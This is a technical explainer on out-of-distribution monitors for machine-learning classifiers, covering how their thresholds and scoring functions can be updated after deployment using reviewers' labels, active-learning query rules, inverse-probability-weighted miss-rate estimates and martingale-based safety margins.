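# Updating an out-of-distribution monitor after deployment by active learning

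## What is an out-of-distribution monitor, and why update it after deployment?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is software that runs beside a machine-learning model, checks each input, and flags those unlike the data the model was built for. The model is often a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It assigns every input to one of these classes, often with high confidence, even when none is correct. Most monitors keep the settings they were deployed with, but some continue to learn by sending selected inputs to a person and adjusting to the answers.

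A classifier trained to label brain scans as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease has no correct label for a stroke patient's scan. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses a case like this to explain what an out-of-distribution monitor should do. The monitor gives the scan a score, which is higher when the scan looks more like the training data, and compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 2, for example, and the stroke scan scores 1.3, the monitor flags it and a doctor reads it. If the scan scores 2.4 instead, the classifier's answer goes through unreviewed, and the hospital wrongly records the patient as healthy or as having Alzheimer's.

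Scans of healthy people and of Alzheimer's patients are in-distribution (ID) inputs for this classifier because its developers trained and tested it for such scans. The stroke scan is an OOD input. Whether an input is ID or OOD depends on both the input and the model. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses a similar example in which healthy and tumour scans are ID and an Alzheimer's scan is OOD.

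The rule that gives each input its number is the scoring function, g, and the monitor flags input x when g(x) is at or below the threshold λ. Three rates describe how well this works:

- miss rate = the share of OOD inputs with g(x) > λ, which the monitor wrongly accepts
- acceptance rate = the share of ID inputs with g(x) > λ, which go through without review
- false-alarm rate = 1 − acceptance rate, the share of ID inputs the monitor flags

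Raising λ lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. With a fixed scoring function, that trade is the only one on offer.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Researchers use "false positive" for both kinds of mistake, depending on whether they call ID or OOD inputs the positive class. If a monitor sees 1,000 ID scans and 100 OOD scans, a false positive could be one of the 1,000 ID scans flagged as OOD or one of the 100 OOD scans accepted as ID.

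| Scan | Monitor's decision | Count | Name if ID is positive | Name if OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | accept | 950 | true positive | true negative |
| ID | flag | 50 | false negative | false positive |
| OOD | accept | 60 | false positive | false negative |
| OOD | flag | 40 | true negative | true positive |

The miss rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The monitor's "false positive rate" is therefore 60% in papers that count ID as positive and 5% in papers that count OOD as positive. Vishwakarma and colleagues count ID as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), writing about safety monitors in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a false positive as a valid input that the monitor rejects. The convention has even changed between versions of OpenOOD,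 the benchmark most used for comparing scoring functions on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated ID as positive in *OpenOOD*, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treated OOD as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

The same problem affects the widely quoted false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. With ID as positive, FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With OOD as positive, it is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses the second definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical images, mixes the two by treating OOD as positive but setting the threshold where 95% of ID data pass. Taken literally, that definition would always give an FPR95 of 5%, but the reported averages range from 12%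 to 93%.

### How monitors score an input

Output-based scores use the classifier's final numbers. The simplest is the probability of the top class, which is assumed to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs for all classes. Distance-based scores use features, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, for instance from the centre of the nearest class or from the closest stored examples. Reconstruction-based scores measure how accurately a network trained to rebuild ID inputs can rebuild a new input. A large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The designer flips the sign of distances and reconstruction errors so that a higher score still means more like ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and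 colleagues, 2024) surveys all three types.

The choice of score made a large difference when Gutbrod and colleagues tested brain scans in a setup much like the hospital example. They trained a classifier on magnetic resonance scans of cognitively normal people and Alzheimer's patients, then gave it scans with stroke lesions, scans with large brain tumours, and CT scans. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, which is 50% for guessing. The top-class probability reached 53.5% and the energy score 49.4%, both close to guessing. Distance from the class centres reached 96.2%, and distance from the nearest stored examples 97.7%. The classifier's outputs for "cognitively normal" were nearly identical on stroke scans and ID scans. In a benchmark of surgical video, the classifier's average confidence in the label "grasper" was higher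 on frames from a different kind of operation (94%) than on ID frames (79%), contrary to the assumption behind confidence scores.

The ranking reverses on everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues paired ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with OOD images that are hard to distinguish from it. Distance from class centres reached 55.4%, against 76.0% for the top-class probability. They compared about 40 methods and found none that was best in every case. A high result on medical images also doesn't prove that a monitor recognises unfamiliar disease. Gutbrod and colleagues' best method combines distances from several layers of the network. They attribute much of its success to differences in imaging equipment and similar factors, and it did far worse when only the cell type changed. A designer who cannot predict which OOD inputs will arrive has little basis for choosing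 a score in advance.

### Why the usual threshold leaves misses uncontrolled

Designers usually have plenty of ID data and few OOD examples, so they set the threshold from ID data alone. They score a held-out set of ID inputs and set the threshold so that 95% of the scores lie above it. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) contains a recent version of this convention.

This is a sound way to control false alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), on detecting unsafe content in language models, proves that with m independent calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds its target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the true rate is 9.3% with 1,000 inputs and 6.4% with 10,000.

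No such bound holds for the miss rate, because the calculation uses no OOD inputs. For example, Vishwakarma and colleagues draw ID and OOD scores as bell curves centred on 4 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is then about 2.36, and only 0.9% of OOD inputs score above it. If the OOD curve were centred on 3 instead, as it might be for a disease that looks more like Alzheimer's, the miss rate would rise to 74%. The threshold would stay at 2.36 and the acceptance rate at 95%, because the ID data would be the same.

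The same guarantee can hold even when the scoring function is weak. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a monitor that relies on a learned model of the ID data. A poorer model should raise the miss rate, while the false-alarm rate stays at the level the designer set. The 95% is also an average over all ID inputs, so the acceptance rate can differ between kinds of input. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a study of tissue slides, reports on a single threshold that accepted 99% of ID scores overall. That threshold rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant share of the abnormalities that were part of the ID data.

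Miss rates on benchmarks are often high. From the first OpenOOD results, Vishwakarma and colleagues quote miss rates of 60% to 96% at 95% acceptance, and Yamada and colleagues quote 32% to 91% when the ID data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The miss rate depends heavily on how closely the OOD inputs resemble the ID data. OpenOOD separates near-OOD inputs, such as photographs of other everyday objects, from far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits. The stroke scan is a near-OOD input.

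Newer methods catch most far-OOD inputs but still miss many near-OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the method in *OODD* (2025) misses 36.0% of near-OOD and 17.4% of far-OOD inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text together. If we read its FPR95 as a miss rate, as is usual, the method misses no handwritten digits but 37.3% of the images in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with different classes. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, it misses 18.2% of texture photographs and 60.9% of a hand-picked set of near-OOD images.

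*OODD* lists miss rates for the energy score, an older baseline, of 68.6% on near-OOD and 38.4% on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K. These may be false-alarm rates instead, because the AUROC values beside them match those in OpenOOD v1.5 to the second decimal, and v1.5 counts OOD as positive.

Collecting some OOD examples before deployment is of limited help. Vishwakarma and colleagues point out that the OOD inputs can change after deployment even when the ID inputs do not, so a miss rate measured on a small fixed sample guarantees little about the miss rate on later inputs.

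### New classes, changed conditions and ordinary errors

A classifier can fail on an input for several reasons, and an OOD monitor suits some of them better than others. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give examples from driving. The input may belong to a new class, as when a dog runs across the road and the model has no class for dogs, so every label it can give is wrong. Fog, snow or a faulty camera can change the conditions under which known classes appear. The known classes themselves can also look different, as when pedestrians wear winter coats but the training pictures were taken in summer. Finally, the model can make an ordinary error on an input that is just like the training data.

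Researchers agree that new classes are OOD, but disagree about changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, since it still shows a dog and a good classifier should recognize it. Gutbrod and colleagues want monitors to detect such changes, because medical training data are often too scarce to make a classifier robust to them. They class CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, even though the diagnoses are the same.

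Guérin and colleagues argue that safety monitors exist to stop wrong answers, and that the field should judge them on that instead of on OOD detection, which is a stand-in for it. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and propose measuring how well a monitor catches inputs outside it. A model can answer some OOD inputs correctly, which makes them harmless, and get some ID inputs wrong. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step clearly marked where ID ended.

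They also measured what share of a network's errors perfect OOD detection would stop. Using the known ID and OOD labels of 27 test combinations, each with two network designs, they simulated a monitor that never confuses the two. When the OOD inputs were new classes, the monitor stopped a median of less than 93% of the errors, and those it missed were on ID inputs. When the OOD inputs came from changed conditions, or an attacker had altered them to fool the network, the monitor stopped a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

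The 93% figure overstates the benefit of OOD detection if OOD inputs are rare in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a new disease and the classifier is right on 95% of the others. It makes 100 unavoidable errors on the new disease and 495 errors on the other scans, so a perfect OOD monitor would stop only 17% of all errors.

Later work on safety monitors largely accepts this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by model errors, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. Lu and colleagues keep both tasks but name them separately, using "misclassification detection" for errors on ID inputs. Keeping both has some merit. Flagging an input from a new class as OOD is never a false alarm, because every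 answer the model could give is wrong. Retraining a model also changes its scope, but it doesn't change whether a scan shows a stroke.

Researchers disagree about what to ask the reviewer who labels a monitor's inputs. Suppose a classifier that has learned to recognise Alzheimer's labels an Alzheimer's scan healthy. A doctor asked whether the scan is of a kind the classifier learned will say yes, and the monitor becomes more likely to accept similar scans. If asked whether the classifier's answer is right, the doctor will say no, and the monitor becomes more likely to flag them. Asking for the diagnosis answers both questions, because a disease outside the classifier's list means the scan is out-of-distribution (OOD), and a listed disease that differs from the classifier's answer means the classifier made an error. The systems of Vishwakarma and colleagues and of Yamada and colleagues learn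 only whether an input is in-distribution or OOD, so their guaranteed limits on misses do not cover misread Alzheimer's scans.

Some errors are also more hazardous than others. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, note that a car's failure to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is less hazardous than other failures. They propose scoring a monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains, and the useful work the system loses to alarms. To supply labels for this, a reviewer has to say what would follow from acting on the answer, which is a harder question than either of the others.

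### What a monitor can change once it is in use

Under offline design, developers choose and tune the monitor before deployment and then leave it fixed. The doctor who reads the flagged scans still produces labels every day, but they go unused. Runtime updating uses those labels to adjust the monitor. It becomes active learning when the system chooses which inputs the reviewer labels, in order to learn more from fewer labels. The system may include a few inputs the monitor would have accepted, because the flagged inputs don't include any that the monitor missed.

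The threshold is the simplest part to update. Vishwakarma and colleagues leave the scoring function alone and move the threshold to keep the miss rate under a limit such as 5%. In the bell-curve example with the OOD scores centred on 3, the threshold has to rise from 2.36 to about 4.6. This makes the hospital safer, but the acceptance rate for ordinary scans drops from 95% to 26%, so the classifier saves little work because doctors have to read roughly three-quarters of those scans.

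Updating the scoring function can reduce both kinds of mistake because it can shrink the overlap between the two curves. Yamada and colleagues retrain the function on the OOD inputs that reviewers have identified, then set a new threshold. They have to establish safety again for the new function, because a threshold that was safe for the old scores may not be safe for the new ones.

A monitor that scores inputs by distance also depends on its reference data, the stored examples it measures from. Adding or replacing examples changes the scores without retraining the network. *OODD* does this with a dictionary that changes as test inputs arrive. In the hospital, storing confirmed stroke scans would let the monitor give a low score to the next scan that resembles them, even if that scan is also close to the healthy ones.

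## Which inputs should a person be asked to label?

A reviewer's labels can be used to train the monitor to separate ID from OOD inputs, and to estimate how many OOD inputs it misses. Labels chosen for training are often useless for this estimate. The usual baseline for methods that choose training labels is random selection, as in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026).

### Choosing from a pool or from a stream

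In pool-based selection, the system stores a collection of unlabelled inputs. It can score them all, ask a person to label the most useful one, update itself and score the rest again, so an input it passes over can still be chosen later. *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) describes the stream setting, in which the system has to query each input when it arrives or ignore it.

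A hospital monitor works on a stream, so it must decide whether to call a doctor about this morning's scan before it sees this afternoon's. The label also helps the patient directly, because in the system of Vishwakarma and colleagues the reviewer's answer replaces the automatic one. The hospital could store accepted scans and review a selection every night. This would turn the stream into a pool and let the hospital compare scans, but the classifier would already have given its answer on every one of them.

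Experiments on streams must process inputs in the order they arrive. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images, scoring each image using feedback on earlier images only. Many of the selection rules below come from pool experiments, where the system could see the whole collection before choosing, so they may help a stream monitor less.

### What labels on flagged inputs cannot reveal

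The simplest rule is to label everything the monitor flags. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, use this rule for a monitor that learns new classes. A person names the class of each flagged image, and once enough images of a new class have been collected, the system retrains to include it. They note that precision, the share of warnings that were correct, is the only score they can compute while the monitor is in use, because they have labels only for flagged inputs.

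Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 OOD inputs and accepts the other 100. It also flags 300 ID inputs. Reviewers label only the 1,200 flagged inputs, so they calculate a precision of 75% and find no misses. If the monitor had accepted 9,000 OOD inputs instead of 100, its miss rate would have been 91% instead of 10%, but the reviewers would have seen the same 1,200 inputs and calculated the same precision.

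To close this blind spot, Vishwakarma and colleagues and Yamada and colleagues also send the reviewer a random share p of the accepted inputs. With p = 20%, reviewers find about 20 of the 100 missed inputs. Adding these to the 900 flagged ones gives a miss rate of 20/920, or about 2%, which is far too low. The reviewers saw every flagged OOD input but only one in five of the accepted ones, so each of the 20 has to count five times:

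(20 × 5) / (900 + 20 × 5) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If the system had probability πᵢ of sending input i for labelling, a labelled input counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimated miss rate = (sum of 1/πᵢ over labelled OOD inputs that the monitor accepted) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all labelled OOD inputs)

An OOD input enters the sums with probability πᵢ and counts as 1/πᵢ when it does, so it contributes 1 on average. Both sums are therefore correct on average, and their ratio approaches the true miss rate as labels accumulate. This works only if every πᵢ is known and above zero. If the system never queries some kind of input, no weighting can account for the misses on inputs of that kind.

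Yamada and colleagues use this ratio. Vishwakarma and colleagues weight only the numerator. Their formula counts each accepted OOD input that nobody reviewed as zero, so it is correct on average only if the denominator includes those inputs, which a deployed monitor can't count. Dividing by the 920 OOD inputs that reviewers identified gives 10.9% in the example, which errs on the safe side.

The estimate gets noisier as p falls. If the monitor missed M OOD inputs, the estimated number of misses has variance M(1 − p)/p, so for small p, halving p roughly doubles the variance. The table assumes that the monitor accepted 10,000 inputs, of which 100 were OOD.

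| Share of accepted inputs reviewed | Reviews | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated 100 misses | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 44 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 99 | 37% |

At 1%, reviewers have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no misses and estimating the miss rate as zero. If they find one miss, it counts as 100. Some methods add safety margins to these estimates when setting the threshold, and those margins also widen as p falls.

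### Inputs near the threshold

Random review is a poor way to teach the monitor. In the example, 99 of every 100 accepted inputs are ID inputs that it already handles correctly. Uncertainty sampling, the standard alternative in active learning, picks the inputs whose labels are hardest to predict. For a monitor, these are the inputs scored near the boundary between ID and OOD.

The boundary can mean several things. Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, argued that the usual 95% threshold is the wrong place to look. They worked with a pool that mixed ID photographs, noisy photographs of the same classes, and photographs of new classes. The method, whose name stands for Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning, looks for the score at which known and new classes are equally common, since a label there is as unpredictable as a coin toss. It works as follows:

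1. Start with an interval that covers all scores.
2. Pick a random input with a score inside the interval and ask for its label.
3. Narrow the interval to the scores where the balance point could still lie, and repeat until half the label budget is gone.
4. Estimate the balance point as the score that maximises the number of known-class labels above it minus the number of new-class labels above it.
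5. Spend the other half of the budget on the nearest inputs, with equal numbers from each side.
6. Retrain the classifier and the monitor on the labels.

Steps 1 to 3 are a noisy binary search. An ordinary binary search discards half the interval after each answer. Here, most scores can come from either kind of input, so a single label is weak evidence, and the algorithm discards only scores that the labels so far make very unlikely.

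Bai and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules, using 500 labels for each. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and texture photographs as the new-class inputs.

| Rule | ID inputs labelled | Noisy known-class inputs labelled | New-class inputs labelled | Miss rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most anomalous first | 0 | 87 | 413 | 8.5% |
| Nearest the 95% threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 9.5% |
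| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 4.7% |

In the main experiments, AHA used 1,000 labels. Its miss rate, averaged over five collections of new-class images, was 3.5%, compared with 19.3% for SCONE, an earlier method that uses the same kind of pool without labels. Accuracy on the noisy photographs rose from 85.0% to 90.0%. The paper gives two different miss rates for SCONE on one collection, 10.86% and 0.08%. If the lower one is right, SCONE's average is 17.2%, which is still much higher than AHA's.

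Most of that lead came from having labels at all. On the texture photographs, SCONE missed 37.2%, a monitor trained on 1,000 randomly chosen labels missed 9.5%, and AHA missed 5.6%. The choice of inputs also mattered less as the number of labels grew. In a separate comparison, AHA missed 14.8% with 100 labels and the most-anomalous-first rule missed 17.6%, but with 2,000 labels they missed 2.0% and 2.6%. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reports similarly diminishing returns for a related method, whose miss rate fell from 22.2% with 100 labels to 4.9% with 1,000, but only to 3.6% with 2,000. These experiments drew the new-class images in the pool and the test from the same collections, so they show how well a monitor learns to detect kinds of novelty already in its pool. A hospital would also want to know how well it detects a disease that was not in the pool.

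Ye and colleagues applied near-boundary selection to streams. Their system, CHILD, records all scores so far and finds the value that best splits them into a low and a high group. It asks for a label when an image's score falls in a narrow band just above that split, on the ID-like side, because the monitor is likely to accept OOD images that score there. On one set of skin images, this band worked better overall than a band below the split or one covering both sides. CHILD uses the labels to adjust the scores of later images according to how closely they resemble the labelled ones.

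With reviewers labelling at most 5% of the stream, CHILD reduced the average miss rate on four medical benchmarks from 72.6% to 60.3%, at 95% acceptance. Random queries with the same score adjustment reached 62.5%, so targeted selection accounts for about 2 points of the 12-point reduction. On one set of tissue images, random selection had a lower miss rate than targeted selection (17.9% against 22.4%). Ye and colleagues attribute the small benefit there to redundancy, because the images inside the band sometimes resembled one another.

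*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, August 2026) found no benefit from targeted selection. The experiment corrected a detector of faulty factory products by editing its stored examples of normal ones. Random and uncertainty-based queries gave statistically indistinguishable results in all 15 product categories, partly because the simulated expert had time to review every error in the pool, so the order hardly mattered. The experimenters also used the true labels to build that pool, which included defects the detector had accepted. A factory would have no such list. The result suggests that a large enough review budget makes the order of queries unimportant, but it doesn't show how to find the defects a detector misses.

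Near-boundary selection also overlooks some of the monitor's misses, because they are far from the boundary. In the surgical-video benchmark described earlier, the classifier was more confident on frames from an unfamiliar operation than on ID frames. A system that queries only frames with borderline scores would never ask a surgeon to label those frames.

### Groups of similar inputs

Inputs with similar scores can still be very different, and reviewers can spend much of their time on inputs that are nearly identical. Another rule is to group similar unusual inputs and ask a person to label one or two from each group. If 50 flagged scans all show the same kind of lesion, a doctor may need to read only a few to identify what the monitor has flagged. How much time this saves depends on the grouping, since one label could be wrong for part of a mixed group. Some commercial guardrails cluster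 live traffic in a similar way.

Grouping is useful when searching for many kinds of novelty. The goal of rare-category detection, a related field, is to find at least one example of every class with as few queries as possible. In *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, Das, Islam and colleagues (2019) aim to make each batch of queries more varied, so that an analyst who labels several cases at once doesn't see the same anomaly repeatedly. Their algorithm builds compact descriptions of the anomalies found so far and uses them to choose different anomalies.

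Most work on open-set active learning has the opposite aim to updating a monitor. The goal is usually to train a classifier on known classes, so labels for unknown classes are largely wasted. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) estimates how likely each input is to belong to a known class and favours the likely ones. Used to update a monitor, this rule would filter out the OOD examples the monitor most needs. Not all researchers in the field consider labels for unknown classes a waste. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes a debate over whether to prioritise purity, the share of queries that hit known classes, or informativeness, and cites work in which carefully chosen unknown examples improved the classifier.

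### Showing the most anomalous cases first

Active anomaly discovery is a method for analysts who search a large dataset for fraud, intrusions or other rare events. Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, start from a detector that averages the scores of many simple ones. Each simple detector projects the data onto a random line and gives a high score to cases that land where few others do. In this literature a high score means unusual, the reverse of the convention for OOD monitors. The loop has four steps:

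1. Score every case as w · z, where z lists the scores from the simple detectors and w their weights, which start out equal.
2. Show the analyst the highest-scoring case that has no label yet.
3. Record the verdict, anomalous or normal.
4. Adjust the weights so that known anomalies score above a cutoff q and known normal cases score below it, then return to step 1.

The cutoff q is the score that separates the top 3% of cases from the rest. A known anomaly whose score w · z is below q adds a penalty of q − w · z, and a known normal case whose score is above q adds w · z − q. Other terms favour weights that rank every known anomaly above every known normal case and that stay close to their starting values, since the original detector was already reasonably good. The loop ends when the analyst's query budget runs out, and Das and colleagues expect that budget to be fewer than 100 queries.

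Siddiqui and colleagues give an example of why the verdicts help. A computer's password file can look anomalous because programs access it in unusual ways, but a security analyst knows the reason and isn't interested. After the analyst marks it normal, the algorithm gives less weight to whatever made the file stand out, and similar files move down the list.

A year later, Das, Wong and colleagues applied the same loop to isolation forests in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017). An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The analyst's verdicts change the weights of the regions created by the splits. Analysts sometimes found twice as many anomalies with feedback as without it. Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the optimisation in step 4 with a much simpler update after each verdict.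 The discovery rate more than doubled on some datasets, but on one group of benchmarks a version of their method found slightly fewer anomalies than the detector without feedback. They also tested it on records of staged attacks on real computers, where it found malicious files and processes significantly earlier.

Astronomers use the method to look for unusual objects, and software such as *Coniferest* (2024) makes it available to others. *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) found that the method's results are sensitive to the forest's initial random state.

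All these experiments count how many anomalies the analyst sees. According to the 2016 paper, its experiments don't measure how well the detector predicts new data, so the method is unsuitable for estimating a miss rate. By this count, an analyst who finds 45 anomalies in 60 queries has done well whether 5 or 5,000 remain. The queries also aren't a random sample. The algorithm always shows the analyst the top-ranked case, and every other case has zero chance of being selected, so inverse-probability weighting can't correct the bias.

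Feedback can make the sample even less representative. In their 2017 experiments, Das and colleagues saw queries move towards regions where the analyst had confirmed anomalies and away from regions where top-ranked cases had turned out normal. They warn that setting one of the penalties high discourages exploration. In the hospital, a few confirmed strokes would bring more stroke scans to the top of the list, which helps collect examples for retraining the scoring function, but a rare infection that looks nearly normal could stay far down it.

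### Combining the rules under a budget

A team that needs labels both to update the monitor and to estimate its misses can vary the probability of review instead of choosing between the rules. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes the general form, in which each input x has its own probability π(x) of going to a person. This probability is usually higher when the model is less certain, and the expected cost must stay within a budget. A hospital could review all flagged scans, half of the accepted scans just above the threshold, and 2% of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each miss found just above the threshold twice and each miss found among the rest 50 times. Most of the extra labels would then come from the region where they improve the monitor most, and every region would still be checked. The estimate would be less stable, though,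 because a single miss among the confident scores adds 50 to the total.

The number of reviews is F + pA, where F is the number of flagged inputs, A is the number of accepted inputs, and p is the share of accepted inputs sent for review. F is often the larger term. In the earlier example with a threshold of about 4.6, the monitor flagged about 740 of every 1,000 ordinary scans, and reviewing 10% of the other 260 adds only 26 reviews. Anyone who has time to read all the flagged scans usually has time for some random checks as well.

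A fixed cap is harder to work with. Ye and colleagues allow reviews for 5% of the stream. CHILD queries any image in its band while any budget remains, so an early run of borderline images could use it all up. If the monitor flags more inputs than reviewers can read, the system has to sample the flagged inputs too and weight them by their own probabilities. It also needs a safe default for any that nobody reads. Reviewers' working time can still vary under a cap on labels, because a borderline scan may take a doctor much longer than a clear one.

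### Late answers and cases nobody can settle

Most of these methods assume that labels arrive immediately. Lukina and colleagues state this assumption and note that time-critical applications would have to delay the queries and updates. In medicine, the label may depend on a biopsy or on how the illness develops. Until the label arrives, the system shouldn't count the case as ID. Suppose 10 of the 20 missed inputs in the random sample are still waiting for a test result. Treating those 10 as ID gives an estimated miss rate of 50/950, or 5.3%, when the true figure is 10%. Waiting to calculate the rate until every case from a given week has a label avoids this error, but the estimate is then always out of date.

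Lukina and colleagues mention that in medical imaging there may be no authority who can label every input correctly. The difficulty depends partly on what the person is asked. Ye and colleagues propose asking for a diagnosis or for a judgement on whether the case falls within the system's intended use. They haven't tried this with doctors, as their experiments take the answers from benchmark labels.

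Experts sometimes disagree about a label for good reasons, and better questions don't help in those cases. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that active learning often assumes a single true label per input, and argues for separating plausible differences of opinion from mistakes. One way to do this is to let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and to report the miss rate as a range. If reviewers of the random 20% sample find 20 OOD inputs and can't settle another 10, the estimated miss rate ranges from 10% (all 10 are ID) to 14.3% (all 10 are OOD). Near-boundary selection is likely to produce more of these cases than random review, because inputs that are hard for the monitor to classify are often hard for people too.

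## How can the alarm threshold be moved safely as labels arrive?

When only the threshold moves, as in the method of Vishwakarma and colleagues, the goal is the lowest threshold whose miss rate stays within a chosen limit α, such as 5%:

λ* = the smallest λ for which miss rate(λ) ≤ α

The lowest safe threshold, λ*, lets the most ID inputs through without review. It depends only on the scores of OOD inputs, so it stays the same if OOD inputs become rarer or the ID inputs change. A hospital doesn't know what scores future OOD scans will get, so it has to estimate λ* from the doctors' labels.

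### Adjusting the threshold after each mistake

Lin, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2022) tried a simpler rule in *Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop*. The threshold goes up by a small fraction of the input's score when a label reveals a miss, and down by the same fraction when it reveals a false alarm.

The threshold stops drifting when the steps up and down cancel out. If all steps were the same size, this would happen when misses were as frequent as false alarms, so the final miss rate would depend on how common OOD inputs are. With the earlier bell curves, where ID scores are centred on 4 and OOD scores on 0, the threshold would settle at 2 if half of all inputs were OOD, and the miss rate would be 2.3%. If only 1% were OOD, it would settle near 1, and the miss rate would be about 15%.

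Lin and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with five sets of OOD images. They asked for labels only when a score was close to the threshold, so they labelled between 13% and 50% of inputs, depending on the scoring function. In the long run, the system made about as few mistakes as one that labelled every input. However, a low total number of mistakes does not limit the miss rate. The 2024 method sets that limit.

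### The procedure

1. Set the threshold above every possible score, so that the monitor flags every input and a person reviews it.
2. Score each new input. If the monitor flags it, send it for review. If the monitor accepts it, send it for review with probability p, which was 20% in the experiments.
3. If a reviewer labels the input, record its score and label, and use the reviewer's answer in place of the classifier's.
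4. Estimate the miss rate at each candidate threshold from the recorded OOD scores, counting randomly checked inputs 1/p times.
5. Add a safety margin ψ to each estimate. Choose the lowest candidate for which the estimate plus ψ is at most α. If no candidate qualifies, keep flagging everything.
6. Return to step 2.

Every recorded OOD score helps test every candidate threshold. A stroke scan that scored 3.1 counts as a miss for a threshold of 3.0 but not for one of 3.2, regardless of the threshold in use when the scan arrived. The estimated miss rate never rises as the candidate threshold increases, so a binary search finds the right candidate quickly.

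The threshold usually falls as labels accumulate and the margin shrinks, but it rises again if new labels raise the estimated miss rate. Reviewers also correct the misses they find in random checks, so if the miss rate is 5% and the chance of a check is p = 20%, about 4% of OOD inputs receive a wrong automatic answer.

### Why the estimate needs a margin

The estimated miss rate can be too low by chance. Suppose the true miss rate at some threshold is 8% and reviewers have labelled 100 OOD inputs. There is then an 18% chance that five or fewer of them score above the threshold, which would make the threshold look safe. The search in step 5 makes this worse because it picks the lowest threshold that passes, and so tends to select one whose estimate happens to be too low. When Vishwakarma and colleagues ran the procedure without a margin, the miss rate went over the limit.

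A margin calculated for a single threshold is too small if the system chooses from 1,000 candidates. The method therefore divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among the candidates. With δ = 10%, each candidate gets 0.01%, so the chance that any of the 1,000 estimates is too low by more than the margin is at most 10%.

The margin also has to hold at all times, because the system checks the estimate after every label. A fixed margin of two standard errors is usually wide enough at any one check, but the error is certain to exceed it eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value over an unlimited number of checks. The margin therefore has to include a term that grows with the number of labels N. This term grows as log log N, which is slow enough that the margin as a whole still shrinks.

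Ordinary bounds also assume that the labelled inputs are independent. This holds while reviewers see every input, but not once the monitor accepts its first one. If the first OOD scans happen to score low, the threshold drops sooner, the monitor accepts more scans, and doctors see only a fifth of those. The scans they label later therefore depend on how the earlier ones scored.

This dependence can be handled because the 1/p weights keep the expected error of the next OOD input at zero, whatever has happened so far. A running total of such errors is a martingale, so Vishwakarma and colleagues base their margin on Balsubramani's 2015 martingale bound. Yamada and colleagues use the same bound for the same reason.

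### The margin formula

ψ = √( (3c / N) × [2 ln ln(3cN / 2) + ln(2L / δ)] )

- N = the number of OOD inputs that reviewers have identified
- L = the number of candidate thresholds
- δ = the allowed probability that the margin ever fails
- c = 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of the N inputs that came from random checks

The square root covers the whole expression, including the bracket. The root is in the same place in Proposition 1 of the paper by Yamada and colleagues, which has extra terms because their scoring function changes too. If the root covered only 3c/N, the 17,450 labels calculated below would become about 271,000.

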